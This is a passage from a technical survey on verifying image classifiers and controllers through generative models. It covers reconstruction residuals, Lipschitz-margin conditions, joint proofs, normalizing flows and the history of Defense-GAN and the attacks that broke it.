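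The measured errors are more useful. They are squared differences averaged over pixels and then over test images. For scale, the table compares the error of the best match found with the average error of a random image from the same set.

| Kind of change | Best match found | Random image from the set |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, scaling and shifting of MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Blur, weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.005 | 0.029 |
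| Lighting changes in photographed scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

All three best-match figures are upper bounds, because Wong and Kolter used an encoder and a local search, which may miss the best match. On the digits, the encoder's code gave an error of 0.29, and 50 steps of gradient descent from that code reduced it to 0.11, so at least 0.18 of the encoder's error was search error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same local search ended at 0.006, slightly worse than the 0.005 it started from. Averages also hide the worst cases, which a safety argument depends on.

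Random noise was hard to learn. Wong and Kolter trained two models on digits whose pixels had each changed by up to 0.3, a set that a simple formula describes exactly. The best matches in the learned sets had errors of 0.25 and 0.27. A generator with few latents cannot represent independent changes in hundreds of pixels, so a camera's sensor noise will always add to its range error.

A certificate may also cover a smaller set than the one whose error was measured. For the CIFAR-10 model, Wong and Kolter chose a radius of 28 to include the codes of all the altered images in a validation set. They then certified a classifier with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a code to give a guarantee that holds with high probability. In one setting, they certified 34.7% of test images at radius 2.7 and none at 3.9. About a quarter of the altered images have codes within 2.7,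 so the measured error of 0.005 applies to a far larger set than the certificate covers.

The generator also needs the original photograph, which is available at design time, when an engineer adds fog to a picture of a stop sign. A car driving in fog records only the foggy picture, so a run-time check would first have to reconstruct the clear one.

### Fidelity without fitting the latents

Akinwande and colleagues compared several perception surrogates (generators that replace a camera during verification) on frames held out from the training of their own models. They used the taxiing benchmark and an emergency-braking benchmark in which a car must stop before an obstacle. Their own surrogates, called world models, can have physical latents, such as the sun's altitude. The table gives the root-mean-square error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity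 that equals 1 for identical images.

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Error | SSIM | Latents in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 | Centre of range |
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 | Centre of range |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 | Centre of range |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 | Centre of range |
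| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 | Centre of range |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 | Centre of range |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 | True sun altitude |

The last column, from the paper's appendix, affects how to interpret the errors. Akinwande and colleagues gave each surrogate the recorded state of a frame but did not search for the latents that best matched the frame. Each error is therefore an upper bound on the error with the best-matching latents. The simplified taxiing GAN, the supervised generator from Katz and colleagues' study, might have a lower error if a verifier chose its two latents for each frame. Its error of 0.0407 at the centre of the range corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.46 on a 128-pixel image.

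The colour comparison is also uneven, because the world model received each frame's true sun altitude and the GAN received no equivalent input. That row shows the largest drop in pixel error, 38%, and some of that drop may come from the extra information. On the grey braking frames, where both surrogates used central latents, the drop was 10%.

The training data also affects the comparison. The simplified taxiing GAN did worse than the world model even though the convolutional model it copies was trained on all 10,000 images, including the 1,002 test frames. For braking, the GANs' training data is unpublished. Akinwande and colleagues trained their colour world model on frames from the same set of simulated drives as the test frames, so the test would penalise the GANs if they were trained on frames rendered under other conditions.

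A proof can be completed even when the generator reproduces images poorly. The grey braking GAN has an SSIM of 0.449, but Akinwande and colleagues used it to settle all 10,000 cells of the benchmark, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. They say the GANs on this benchmark reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. They trained and tested their own world models only on simulated frames, and state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces."

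### Why an optimal generator would not need these measurements

Pividori and colleagues prove that an optimal generator, one whose images have exactly the same probability distribution as real images, can reproduce almost every real image exactly. This seems to eliminate range error. Let U be the set of images that the generator cannot produce. A generated image has zero probability of falling in U, and because the two distributions are the same, so does a real image.

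The proof is correct, but no trained generator is known to meet its assumption, and a generator with fewer latent inputs than pixels cannot meet it for camera images. With k latent inputs, such a generator produces a set of images with at most k dimensions. Sensor noise shifts a photograph in every pixel direction, so the photograph has zero probability of landing exactly on that set. In the two-pixel example with G(z) = (z, 0), the second pixel of every generated image is zero. If noise makes the second pixel of every real image slightly different from zero, the generator reproduces none of them exactly.

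This objection does not apply to simulated images, since they can depend on very few quantities. Katz and colleagues' runway images vary with sideways position, heading and distance along the runway, and their generator has four inputs. An exact match is possible in principle, but the generator still drew some edge lines at the wrong angle. For the bedroom generators, the segmentation statistics show directly that the distributions of generated and real images differ.

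A weaker version of the theorem holds for a nearly optimal generator. If the probabilities of any set of images under the real and generated distributions differ by at most t, then at most a fraction t of real images lie outside the generator's range. But t ignores the distance between images. If the second pixel is 0.001 in every real image and in no generated one, the set of generated images has probability 1 under the generated distribution and 0 under the real one. Then t = 1 and the theorem gives no information, although every real image may lie only 0.001 from a generated one.

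## When a certificate survives reconstruction error

A generator almost never reproduces a photograph x exactly, so a certificate applies to the photograph only if an extra argument, called a transfer condition, shows that the residual r = x − G(ẑ) does not invalidate it. An engineer can get this condition from the network's margin, a larger proof, or a fixed correction added to every generated image, or by running the network on the reconstruction instead of the photograph.

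### A margin larger than the residual's effect

Suppose a network gives one score f(x), and a positive score is the correct answer. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the scores of two images differ by at most L times the distance between the images. Let ẑ be a code in the certified region Zc and let m = f(G(ẑ)) be the margin there. Then

|f(x) − f(G(ẑ))| ≤ L·‖x − G(ẑ)‖.

If the residual is shorter than m/L, the right-hand side is less than m, so f(x) must also be positive.

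In the two-pixel example, the score 1 + 0.5·x1 − 4·x2 has the gradient (0.5, −4), so L = √16.25 ≈ 4.03. The smallest score on a generated image is 0.5, and 0.5/4.03 ≈ 0.124, so every image within 0.124 of a certified image gets a positive score. The image (0.2, 0.1) has a residual of 0.1, which is within this bound, and its score is 0.7. The image (0.2, 0.3) has a residual of 0.3, which exceeds the bound, and the network misclassifies it. Using the margin at the matched code instead of the smallest margin in the region can allow a larger residual. At z = 0.2 the margin is 1.1, which allows a residual of 0.273.

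The condition also rejects images that the network gets right. The image (0.2, −0.3) is as far from its reconstruction as (0.2, 0.3) is, but its score is 2.3. L describes the most damaging direction, and reconstruction errors seldom point exactly that way.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding theorem for a classifier with one score per class. With Euclidean distance, the prediction cannot change within a radius of (F₁ − F₂)/(√2·L), where F₁ and F₂ are the two highest scores. For a regressor, the margin is the unused part of the allowed error. If the lane-marking network is allowed an error of 0.25 and the verifier proves an error of at most 0.15 on generated images, a residual up to 0.10/L is harmless.

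The matched code must lie in Zc, but it doesn't have to be the best one. A poor search lengthens the residual, so the engineer may miss a certificate that applies but cannot wrongly use one that doesn't. The search should clip codes to Zc for this purpose, because only the distance to the nearest certified image matters.

The margin adds little at run time, because the system can compute f(x) and compare it directly with the certified answer. The condition is more useful at design time, because it covers every image within m/L of the certified set, including images not yet recorded. Whether future images will stay within that distance is a statistical question.

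Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate of this kind shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Here the label assumed to be correct comes from the certified region, so it is wrong if the photograph belongs to another region. In the earlier example of the redrawn speed-limit sign, the new code could fall in a region certified for the wrong limit. If the residual is also short enough, the condition guarantees that the network misclassifies the real sign.

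### Finding a usable Lipschitz constant

L must be a proven upper bound. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives one with little computation, but the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the next divides it by 10, while both leave the second pixel unchanged. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1. But the layers' constants are 10 and 1, so their product is 10 and the tolerated residual comes out ten times too small.

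Better methods still give sizeable Lipschitz constants. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified constant of 9.8 for an MNIST classifier with 97.1% accuracy, and tightens a CIFAR-10 bound from 35.45 to 13.58.

The alternative is to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. The margin then gives the radius after a single pass through the network. Brau and colleagues add that training must also produce large margins. This approach doesn't help with a network that already exists, and it excludes ordinary attention layers, which have no simple Lipschitz bound. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced attention with an operation that shifts parts of the feature map sideways, and scaled such networks to between one and two billion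 parameters.

### Real residuals against certified radii

The middle-sized portrait autoencoder that Hanspal and Lomuscio trained had an error of 0.053 per value, for pixel values from −1 to 1. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values, so the typical residual has a length of 0.053 × √12,288 ≈ 5.9. On the 0-to-1 scale that most robustness research uses, the length is 2.9.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the best current methods for Euclidean distance. Hu and colleagues test the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks at radii up to 108/255 (0.42) on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they report gains of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1. The table converts these figures to a common scale, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ImageNet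 images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

| Quantity | Values per image | Euclidean length | Equivalent error per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, portraits of 64 by 64 pixels | 12,288 | 2.9 | 0.027 |
| Residual, portraits of 128 by 128 pixels | 49,152 | 6.7 | 0.030 |
| Test radius, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.42 | 0.0076 |
| Test radius, Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 0.42 | 0.0038 |
| Test radius, ImageNet | 150,528 | 1 | 0.0026 |

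Tiny-ImageNet images are the same size as the smaller portraits, so those two rows can be compared directly. The residual is about seven times the largest test radius. The longest code that Hanspal and Lomuscio tried on portraits of this size has 392 numbers and an error of 0.031, and it still leaves a residual of 1.7, four times that radius. Some images have larger certified radii than the ones tested, but certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows.

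The margin condition would also be hard for an ordinary network to meet. With a constant of 13.58, a residual of 2.9 requires a gap of about 56 between the two highest scores. A gap of 10 already means that the network assigns the top class about 22,000 times the probability of the second.

Randomized smoothing can certify larger radii by adding more noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 2.9 requires that no more than about one vote in 300 million go to another class. With σ = 1, the same radius requires 99.8% of the votes, but the standard deviation of the noise then equals the whole range from black to white.

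### A joint proof over codes and pixel changes

A verifier can cover the neighbourhood of the generated images directly, without a Lipschitz constant. The property becomes

for all z in Zc and all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ for every pixel i, f(G(z) + δ) is in Y.

The proof applies to any photograph that differs from some certified image by at most ρ in each pixel. In the two-pixel example, the lowest score is 0.5 − 4.5ρ, which is 0.005 at ρ = 0.11, so the proof succeeds. It therefore covers a residual of (0.11, 0.11), which is too long, at 0.156, for the region-wide margin condition.

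The engineer can also give each pixel its own limit. If the first pixel may change by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 0.06, the lowest score is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, and the proof still succeeds. The first pixel has little effect on the network's score, so the proof can hold even if the generator reproduces that pixel poorly. The same might be true of background pixels in a photograph.

The joined network is easy to build. The values δᵢ + ρ are never negative, so ReLU layers can carry them alongside the generator unchanged, and the first layer of f then subtracts ρ. However, each pixel adds an input, which greatly increases the total. The taxiing generator built by Katz and colleagues has four inputs and produces 128-pixel images, so the joint proof has 132 inputs. One generator used by Cai and colleagues takes one state variable and four latents, and its 32 by 32 pixel image would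 add 1,024 inputs.

A verifier doesn't have to split the pixel ranges into cells, but they still make verification harder. If a neuron in the first layer of f has 128 weights of size 0.1 and ρ is 0.05, the pixel changes widen the range of the neuron's input by 0.05 × 12.8 = 0.64 on each side. If the range on generated images was 0.2 to 0.9, the neuron was always on. The range is now −0.44 to 1.54, so the verifier has to consider both states or accept a looser bound.

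Proofs through a decoder are already slow without this addition. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's tests, proved queries took 22 seconds on average with the middle-sized decoder. With the largest decoder, the undecided queries reached the 800-second time limit.

Katz and colleagues left the combination of semantic variation and pixel noise to future work, and the later proofs by Cai and colleagues and by Akinwande and colleagues still vary only states and latents. Part of the difficulty is that, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes, there is no established mathematical model of the images a system might meet in the real world. The engineer therefore has to choose ρ from measured residuals.

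That choice depends on the largest pixel errors, which tend to occur along edges. Where the taxiing generator drew the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, pixels along the line can be off by up to the full contrast between line and tarmac. A box wide enough to cover that error everywhere also contains images of runways with no edge line, on which the controller would probably fail. The joint proof works much better for small errors spread over many pixels, such as sensor noise, than for a misplaced line.

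### Carrying the residual along

The engineer can also add the photograph's own residual to every generated image and verify the result:

for all z in Zc, f(G(z) + r) is in Y, with r = x − G(ẑ) held fixed.

When z = ẑ, the input G(ẑ) + r equals x, so if ẑ lies in Zc, the proof covers the photograph however large the residual is. The margin condition rests on a published theorem, but this condition is only a derivation from the definitions of f, G and r.

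Adding the residual r doesn't make the verifier's problem larger, because it changes only the bias of f's first layer. If that layer computes W·x + b, then on the corrected image G(z) + r it computes W·G(z) + (W·r + b). For the image (0.2, 0.1), the residual is (0, 0.1) and the score becomes 0.6 + 0.5z, which is positive on the whole region from −1 to 1. For (0.2, 0.3), the score becomes 0.5z − 0.2, and the verifier finds counterexamples. These include the photograph's own code of 0.2, so the photograph is misclassified. The tuned generator in the earlier example gave the same function, but this correction needs no retraining.

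Each photograph needs its own proof, which limits the method to reference images at design time. The proof also assumes that the residual stays constant as the code moves away from ẑ and the image changes.

That assumption often fails for changes of pose. Suppose a row of five pixels has a white mark on the second pixel, but the generator always draws black. The residual is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). If the camera turns and the mark moves to the third pixel, the corrected image still shows it on the second. The corrected image is then √2 ≈ 1.41 from the real one, while the generator's uncorrected black image is only 1 away. In a portrait, the residual might contain glasses that the generator left out. When the head turns, the corrected image still shows them where the eyes used to be.

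An engineer can test the assumption by photographing the scene before and after the change and computing both residuals, r and r′. Carrying r leaves an error of ‖r′ − r‖, and dropping it leaves ‖r′‖. If the two residuals have the same length, carrying r helps only when the cosine between them is above 0.5. In the five-pixel example the cosine is 0, so carrying r increases the error.

Reusing the original residual r works better for uniform changes of lighting. If the whole scene dims by 20% and the generator dims its own part correctly, the residual shrinks by 20% too. Adding back the original residual then leaves an error of 0.2‖r‖, compared with 0.8‖r‖ without it. A moving lamp is more like a change of pose, because the shadows move too. Wang and colleagues, whose photo-editing method also adds the lost details back in, had to train a separate module to realign them after an edit.

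A joint proof can cover a residual that changes slightly. The verifier checks f(G(z) + r + δ), where r is the fixed residual and δ is its change, so ρ has to bound only δ, not the whole residual.

### Running the network on the reconstruction

The certificate also survives if the engineer changes the deployed system to compute f(G(E(x))) and never pass the photograph to f. If E(x) lies in Zc, the certificate then covers the system's output exactly, however large the residual is. Search error doesn't affect the proof either, because the system checks the same code that it passes to G.

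Reconstruction error now reduces accuracy instead of invalidating the certificate. In the two-pixel example, the system now gives (0.2, 0.3) the correct score of 1.1, but its output can no longer depend on the second pixel. Reconstruction lowered the accuracy of Buzhinsky and colleagues' ordinary scene classifiers by 1.8 percentage points.

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) used this design against adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier err. They expected that the generator could not reproduce the attacker's changes, so reconstruction would remove them, but they offered no proof. For each image, the system searched for a code by gradient descent, typically with 200 steps from each of ten random starts. This took about 0.7 seconds on one graphics card.

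In these results, search error turned into classification error. With 100 steps per start, one classifier was right on 70.4% of unaltered MNIST digits with one start, 98.1% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. More steps didn't always help against attacks. Under one attack, accuracy fell from 93.3% at 400 steps to 90.8% at 1,600, because the longer search also reproduced some of the attacker's noise.

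Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% on MNIST against attackers who knew the whole system. On celebrity portraits, their strongest attack reduced a gender classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 82.1%, compared with 4.6% without the defence.

Stronger attacks soon lowered these figures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found misclassified digits among the generator's own outputs. Turning a real digit into one of them took a perturbation only 1.46 times as large as the one needed to fool the undefended classifier. These images would have fooled the system if its search had been perfect, but the imperfect search moved to a different output, which accidentally protected the classifier. A second attack, which approximated gradients through the search, reduced accuracy to 55%.

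*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the same limit on the size of the changes, and to 5% with the original search settings. The attack looked for misclassified generator outputs that stayed misclassified under added random noise, so that a slightly wrong code would not correct the classification. The limit was generous. It allowed a Euclidean distance of about 4.0 on a 28 by 28 pixel digit, while an average of 1.45 was enough to fool the undefended classifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists Defense-GAN as broken.

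A latent-space certificate would have prevented only part of this. A misclassified generator output is a counterexample, so a verifier cannot certify any region that contains its code. But an attacker can also change the photograph so that the search returns a code in a region certified for another class, in which case the proof holds for the wrong region.

A Lipschitz bound K on the encoder limits this attack, because a pixel change smaller than d/K cannot move a code out of Zc if the code starts at distance d from the edge. Inversion by gradient descent generally has no such bound, because a tiny change in the image can send the search to a different minimum.

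Jalal and colleagues derived a condition that does not require bounding the search. Suppose the system rejects any image whose residual is η or larger. If an attacker changes an accepted image by at most ε and the system accepts the result, the two reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart, by the triangle inequality. If every pair of generator outputs within that distance of each other receives the same class, the attack fails regardless of which codes the search returned.

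Jalal and colleagues used gradient search over pairs of codes to look for images within a distance of 2η + ε that the classifier labels differently, where η is the largest reconstruction error the system accepts and ε is the size of the perturbation. This search can find violations but cannot prove that none exist. For portraits they set 2η + ε to about 1.57, and 57% of the pairs that met this limit received different classes. After they retrained the classifier on such pairs, the share was 22%. The limit also means that η could be at most 0.78. Hanspal and Lomuscio's middle-sized autoencoder has a typical residual of at least 2.9, so a system built on it would reject most photographs.

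They also argued that a classifier with no such pairs would be safe on real images close to the generator's range. This holds if the classifier receives only reconstructions, but not if it receives the photograph itself. In the two-pixel example, every generated image gets a positive score, yet (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.3) are only 0.3 apart and get opposite labels. In direct tests, the retrained MNIST classifier had 96.3% accuracy under attacks of length up to 1.5, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method. These figures cover only the attacks tested and don't guarantee the same accuracy against others.

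Recent work certifies a similar design by combining it with randomized smoothing. The system adds noise to the photograph, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. The smoothing theorem treats the denoiser and classifier as one function, so the certificate applies to the real photograph and not only to generated images. With high probability, the prediction stays the same within a certified radius of the photograph, but the certificate doesn't cover changes of pose.

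The classifier again receives altered images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that training the classifier to handle the denoiser's output significantly improves the certificates. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps add randomness and lower accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images.

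## Designs that remove the inversion step

Every transfer condition so far must account for the difference between a photograph and its reconstruction. That difference disappears if the proof never passes through a decoder or if the generator has an exact inverse.

### An invertible head on the network's own features

The method that Hanspal and Lomuscio propose takes the codes from inside the network f. It has five steps:

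1. Split f into early layers h, which turn an image into a vector of features, and a task head t, which turns the features into the output, so that f(x) = t(h(x)).
2. Attach a small encoding head q to the features. The head is invertible, and its output has as many numbers as its input. The code of an image is E(x) = q(h(x)).
3. Train q together with a decoder, as in a VAE, so that nearby codes correspond to similar images.
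4. Choose the certified region Zc among these codes, for example as the segment between the codes of two photographs.
5. Run the verifier on t(q⁻¹(z)) for all z in Zc.

The verifier does not analyze the decoder or the early layers. If a photograph x has its code in Zc, inverting the head recovers its features, q⁻¹(E(x)) = h(x), so the certified output for that code is t(h(x)) = f(x). The photograph needs no reconstruction, so there is no residual. Checking whether the certificate applies takes one pass through h and q.

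In the two-pixel example, let h(x) = 0.5·x1 − 4·x2, t(u) = 1 + u and q(u) = 2u. The verified function is 1 + z/2, which is at least 0.5 on the region [−1, 1]. The image (0.2, 0.1) has the code −0.6 and a score of 0.7, and the certificate covers it because its code is in the region. The image (0.2, 0.3), which the network misclassifies, has the code −2.2, which is outside the region.

The framework in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* also gives exact coverage, but it requires a classifier built on a generative model's encoder. Here the engineer instead starts with the network to be verified and attaches the encoder to it.

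In the experiments, a single-layer head was enough for good reconstructions. A fully connected layer is invertible only if its weight matrix has no singular value at or near zero. A singular value measures how much the matrix stretches or shrinks one direction, so if it is 0.001, the inverse magnifies rounding errors a thousandfold in that direction. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore check the singular values after training.

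### Results on 100 pairs of portraits

Hanspal and Lomuscio ran the mirror-image test of gender classifiers, described earlier, on their own heads and on the usual pipeline, which verifies decoded pictures. They tested each pipeline on 100 segments. The table compares their heads with the middle-sized decoder, which proved more queries than the other two decoders at both image sizes. The times are averages over proved queries.

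| Pipeline | Image size | Activations to analyse | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 64 × 64 | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| Head, 32 numbers | 64 × 64 | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Head, 192 numbers | 64 × 64 | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Head, 392 numbers | 64 × 64 | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |
| Decoder | 128 × 128 | 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 s |
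| Head, 64 numbers | 128 × 128 | 64 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Head, 392 numbers | 128 × 128 | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 s |

The heads left no queries undecided and took a fraction of the time. With larger classifiers on traffic signs and rendered 3D objects, they proved between 92 and 96 of 100 queries.

Speed explains only part of the gap, because the two pipelines verify different properties. Hanspal and Lomuscio also used a gradient search along the segments to attack both pipelines. On the smaller portraits, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 64% to 69% on decoded pictures and 87% to 91% on the features. The feature-space property is therefore easier to satisfy, regardless of the verifier. Either the decoded pictures contain artifacts that confuse the classifier, or the segments in feature space miss difficult poses. Photographs of the same heads at intermediate angles would show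 which explanation is right.

The test may be easy with the shortest heads. If q⁻¹ and t were both linear, scores would change linearly along a straight segment of codes, so a correct answer at both ends would guarantee a correct answer everywhere between them. The pipeline with 32 numbers has a single layer of 64 activations, so it is close to that case.

When a query fails, the verifier returns a code z* for which t(q⁻¹(z*)) is wrong. A person can inspect z* only as a picture, and decoding it reintroduces reconstruction error. When Hanspal and Lomuscio ran the full network on the decoded pictures, it misclassified 34% of the counterexamples on portraits, 85% on traffic signs and 70% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. A gradient search starting from z* raised these shares to 100%, 92% and 96%, typically in 3 to 11 steps, compared with 150 to 385 for a search from scratch.

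Some of the failures may not correspond to any image. If h ends in a ReLU layer, its features are never negative, but q⁻¹ can return negative numbers. A code that q⁻¹ maps to negative numbers can make the verifier reject a property that holds for every real image, but it cannot lead to a false proof.

### What the head leaves open

The network under test helps define the region it is tested on. Hanspal and Lomuscio respond that h and q together can be treated as an ordinary encoder, with q⁻¹ as a less compute-intensive substitute for a decoder followed by h. This is right for the proof, but the design weakens a run-time check. With a separate encoder, the matched region gives a separate indication of what the image shows. Here, the code comes from the same features f uses for its answer, so f's answer necessarily matches the region whenever the check accepts an image.

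In the example, (0.2, 0) and (1, 0.1) have the same feature, 0.1, and the same code, 0.2, so the network gives both a score of 1.1. If the correct answer for (1, 0.1) were negative, the network would be wrong, but the check would still accept the image. Hanspal and Lomuscio consider it an advantage that images with the same code get the same answer, and it is one for proving stability.

Their method also does not solve the problem of incomplete encodings, where real variations get codes outside the region. The segment contains the exact codes of its two end photographs, whereas the usual pipeline replaces the photographs with reconstructions, but the segment still has no width. A ball around one code does have width, but for codes of 32 numbers, the largest ball that the verifier could handle had a radius of 0.01 in each coordinate, and the verifier succeeded on fewer than 10% of queries.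 The codes follow a distribution close to a standard normal one, so each coordinate normally varies by about 1.

Intervals along a single coordinate did better. For many images, the verifier certified almost the whole range of each coordinate that Hanspal and Lomuscio had trained to control a known change, such as rotation, but only much shorter intervals along the other coordinates.

An engineer could instead build the region from the codes of many real images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* does something similar for driving, though its proof still includes a decoder. It adds brightened and motion-blurred frames to the data and builds flat-sided latent regions for them, assuming that these changes do not alter the correct control action.

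The last layers of a classifier may discard too much information for any decoder to reconstruct the image. The engineer can attach the head to an earlier layer, but this lengthens the code and adds layers that the proof must cover. Otherwise, the engineer may have to retrain the network as part of the pipeline, and the certificate will cover the retrained network, not the original.

### Normalizing flows

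A normalizing flow gets rid of the residual in the generator itself. It is a generative model made entirely of invertible layers, so its encoder is the exact inverse of its generator and G(E(x)) = x for every image. The usual building block is a coupling layer, which splits its input into two parts and changes one of them by an amount that depends on the other:

G(z1, z2) = (z1, z2 + m(z1)), with the inverse E(x1, x2) = (x1, x2 − m(x1)).

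Here m can be any neural network, because neither direction has to undo m. Later layers swap the roles of the two parts. Training makes the real images as likely as possible under the formula

log p(x) = log p_B(E(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_B is a simple base distribution for the codes and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of E at x. The second term accounts for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes space around x.

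Take m(z1) = 0.5·z1 in the two-pixel example. The score of a generated image is then 1 − 1.5·z1 − 4·z2. The score is at least 0.15 on the region where |z1| ≤ 0.3 and |z2| ≤ 0.1, so the certificate holds there. The photograph (0.2, 0.15) has the code (0.2, 0.05), which lies in the region, and its score is 0.5. The photograph (0.2, 0.3) has the code (0.2, 0.2), which lies outside the region.

With a flow, the membership check settles whether the proof covers x. If E(x) is in Zc, then x is one of the generated images in the proof, and f(x) is an allowed output. If E(x) is not in Zc, the proof does not cover x, because no other code could have produced it. Range error and search error are zero, and duplicate codes cannot occur. Unlike the encoding head, a flow does not depend on f and never gives two different images the same code.

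The check still doesn't show that the region contains only what the engineer intended, because images of the wrong kind have codes too. Researchers have found that flows trained on small colour photographs can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves, so a region of "likely" codes may include unfamiliar images.

### When the inverse fails numerically

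A mathematically exact inverse can fail numerically. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) traces the problem to affine coupling layers, which scale the second part of the input as well as shifting it: y2 = s(x1)·x2 + t(x1). Glow, a well-known image flow, uses layers of this type.

In a small example from Behrmann and colleagues, every affine layer has s = 0.1 and t = 0.123456789, so each layer shrinks the difference between two inputs by a factor of 10. After eight layers, a difference of 1 has become 0.00000001, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near the code's value. Two very different inputs can then end up as the same stored code, and the inverse magnifies any rounding error by a factor of 100 million. In general, the inverse multiplies the rounding error in the code by at most its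 Lipschitz constant. Behrmann and colleagues prove that this constant has a global bound for additive layers but not for affine layers.

They then tested other developers' published models, trained on CIFAR-10, on 10,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. The table shows how often the reconstruction error was infinite.

| Images | Glow | Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0% |
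| Places | 24.9% | 0% |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.9% | 0% |
| Random noise (three kinds) | 100% | 0% |

Residual Flow consists of layers with limited Lipschitz constants. Its inverse never broke down, but it was less precise than Glow's on familiar images, with an average error of 0.029 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.000063 for Glow.

A Glow-type model of celebrity portraits also generated some pictures with undefined pixels. Behrmann and colleagues searched within the tiny range of noise that developers add to training images and found valid versions of a training image that the model reconstructed badly. Nothing during training revealed these failures.

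The remedy is to compute G(E(x)) and compare it with x before trusting the certificate. Both average errors on CIFAR-10 are small compared with the radius of 0.42 at which Hu and colleagues tested Lipschitz networks on that dataset, so a network with a proven margin could tolerate them. If the error is infinite, the certificate cannot be used for that image.

### Long codes and oddly shaped regions

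A flow's code has as many numbers as the image, which is 12,288 for a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. Verifiers struggle with far smaller codes. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) reports on systems that transmit a learned code instead of the data. One verifier proved half of the properties with codes of 16 numbers, 13 properties with 32 numbers, and one property with 64.

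*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a flow designed for verifiers. It uses only layers that are piecewise linear and scale volume by the same factor everywhere. Because the factor is constant, the most likely images are exactly those with the most likely codes. If the base distribution depends only on the length of the code, the set of most likely images with a total probability of 1%, for example, comes from a ball of codes whose radius follows from a standard formula. An engineer can therefore choose Zc by probability instead of by eye. *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (2026) uses the same property outside network verification, to describe which uncertain conditions a system should tolerate. In both cases the probability is calculated under the flow's distribution, and real data may fall in the ball more or less often.

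In their preferred versions, Abu Zaid and colleagues measure a code's length by summing the absolute values of its coordinates, which makes the ball a set of linear constraints. Using handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels and one flow per digit, they searched for digits that a classifier recognises with low confidence. The verifier returned noise without the flow, but restricting the search to the most likely 1% of images produced pictures resembling a 7 and an 8.

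In many dimensions, the ball contains codes that a random draw would practically never produce. For example, with 100 coordinates that follow a standard Laplace distribution, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1, but the ball that contains 1% of the probability has a radius of about 78. It therefore contains a code with one coordinate at 78 and all others at zero, and a proof over the ball has to cover the image generated from that code.

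Abu Zaid and colleagues verified only part of the 1% set because ERAN, one of their two verifiers, could not start from a ball of this shape. Both verifiers handled deeper classifiers in seconds, but larger regions were harder. Marabou, the verifier that can also return counterexamples, reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN verified in 20 milliseconds. The flow is also hard to scale up because some of its layers use a full matrix between all pixels, which would have about 151 million entries for a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture.

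### LASSI: a certificate for the deployed classifier

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of this difficulty by varying only one direction of a flow's latent code. Its system, LASSI, certifies individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. For example, a classifier that detects smiles should give the same answer if the person's skin were paler.

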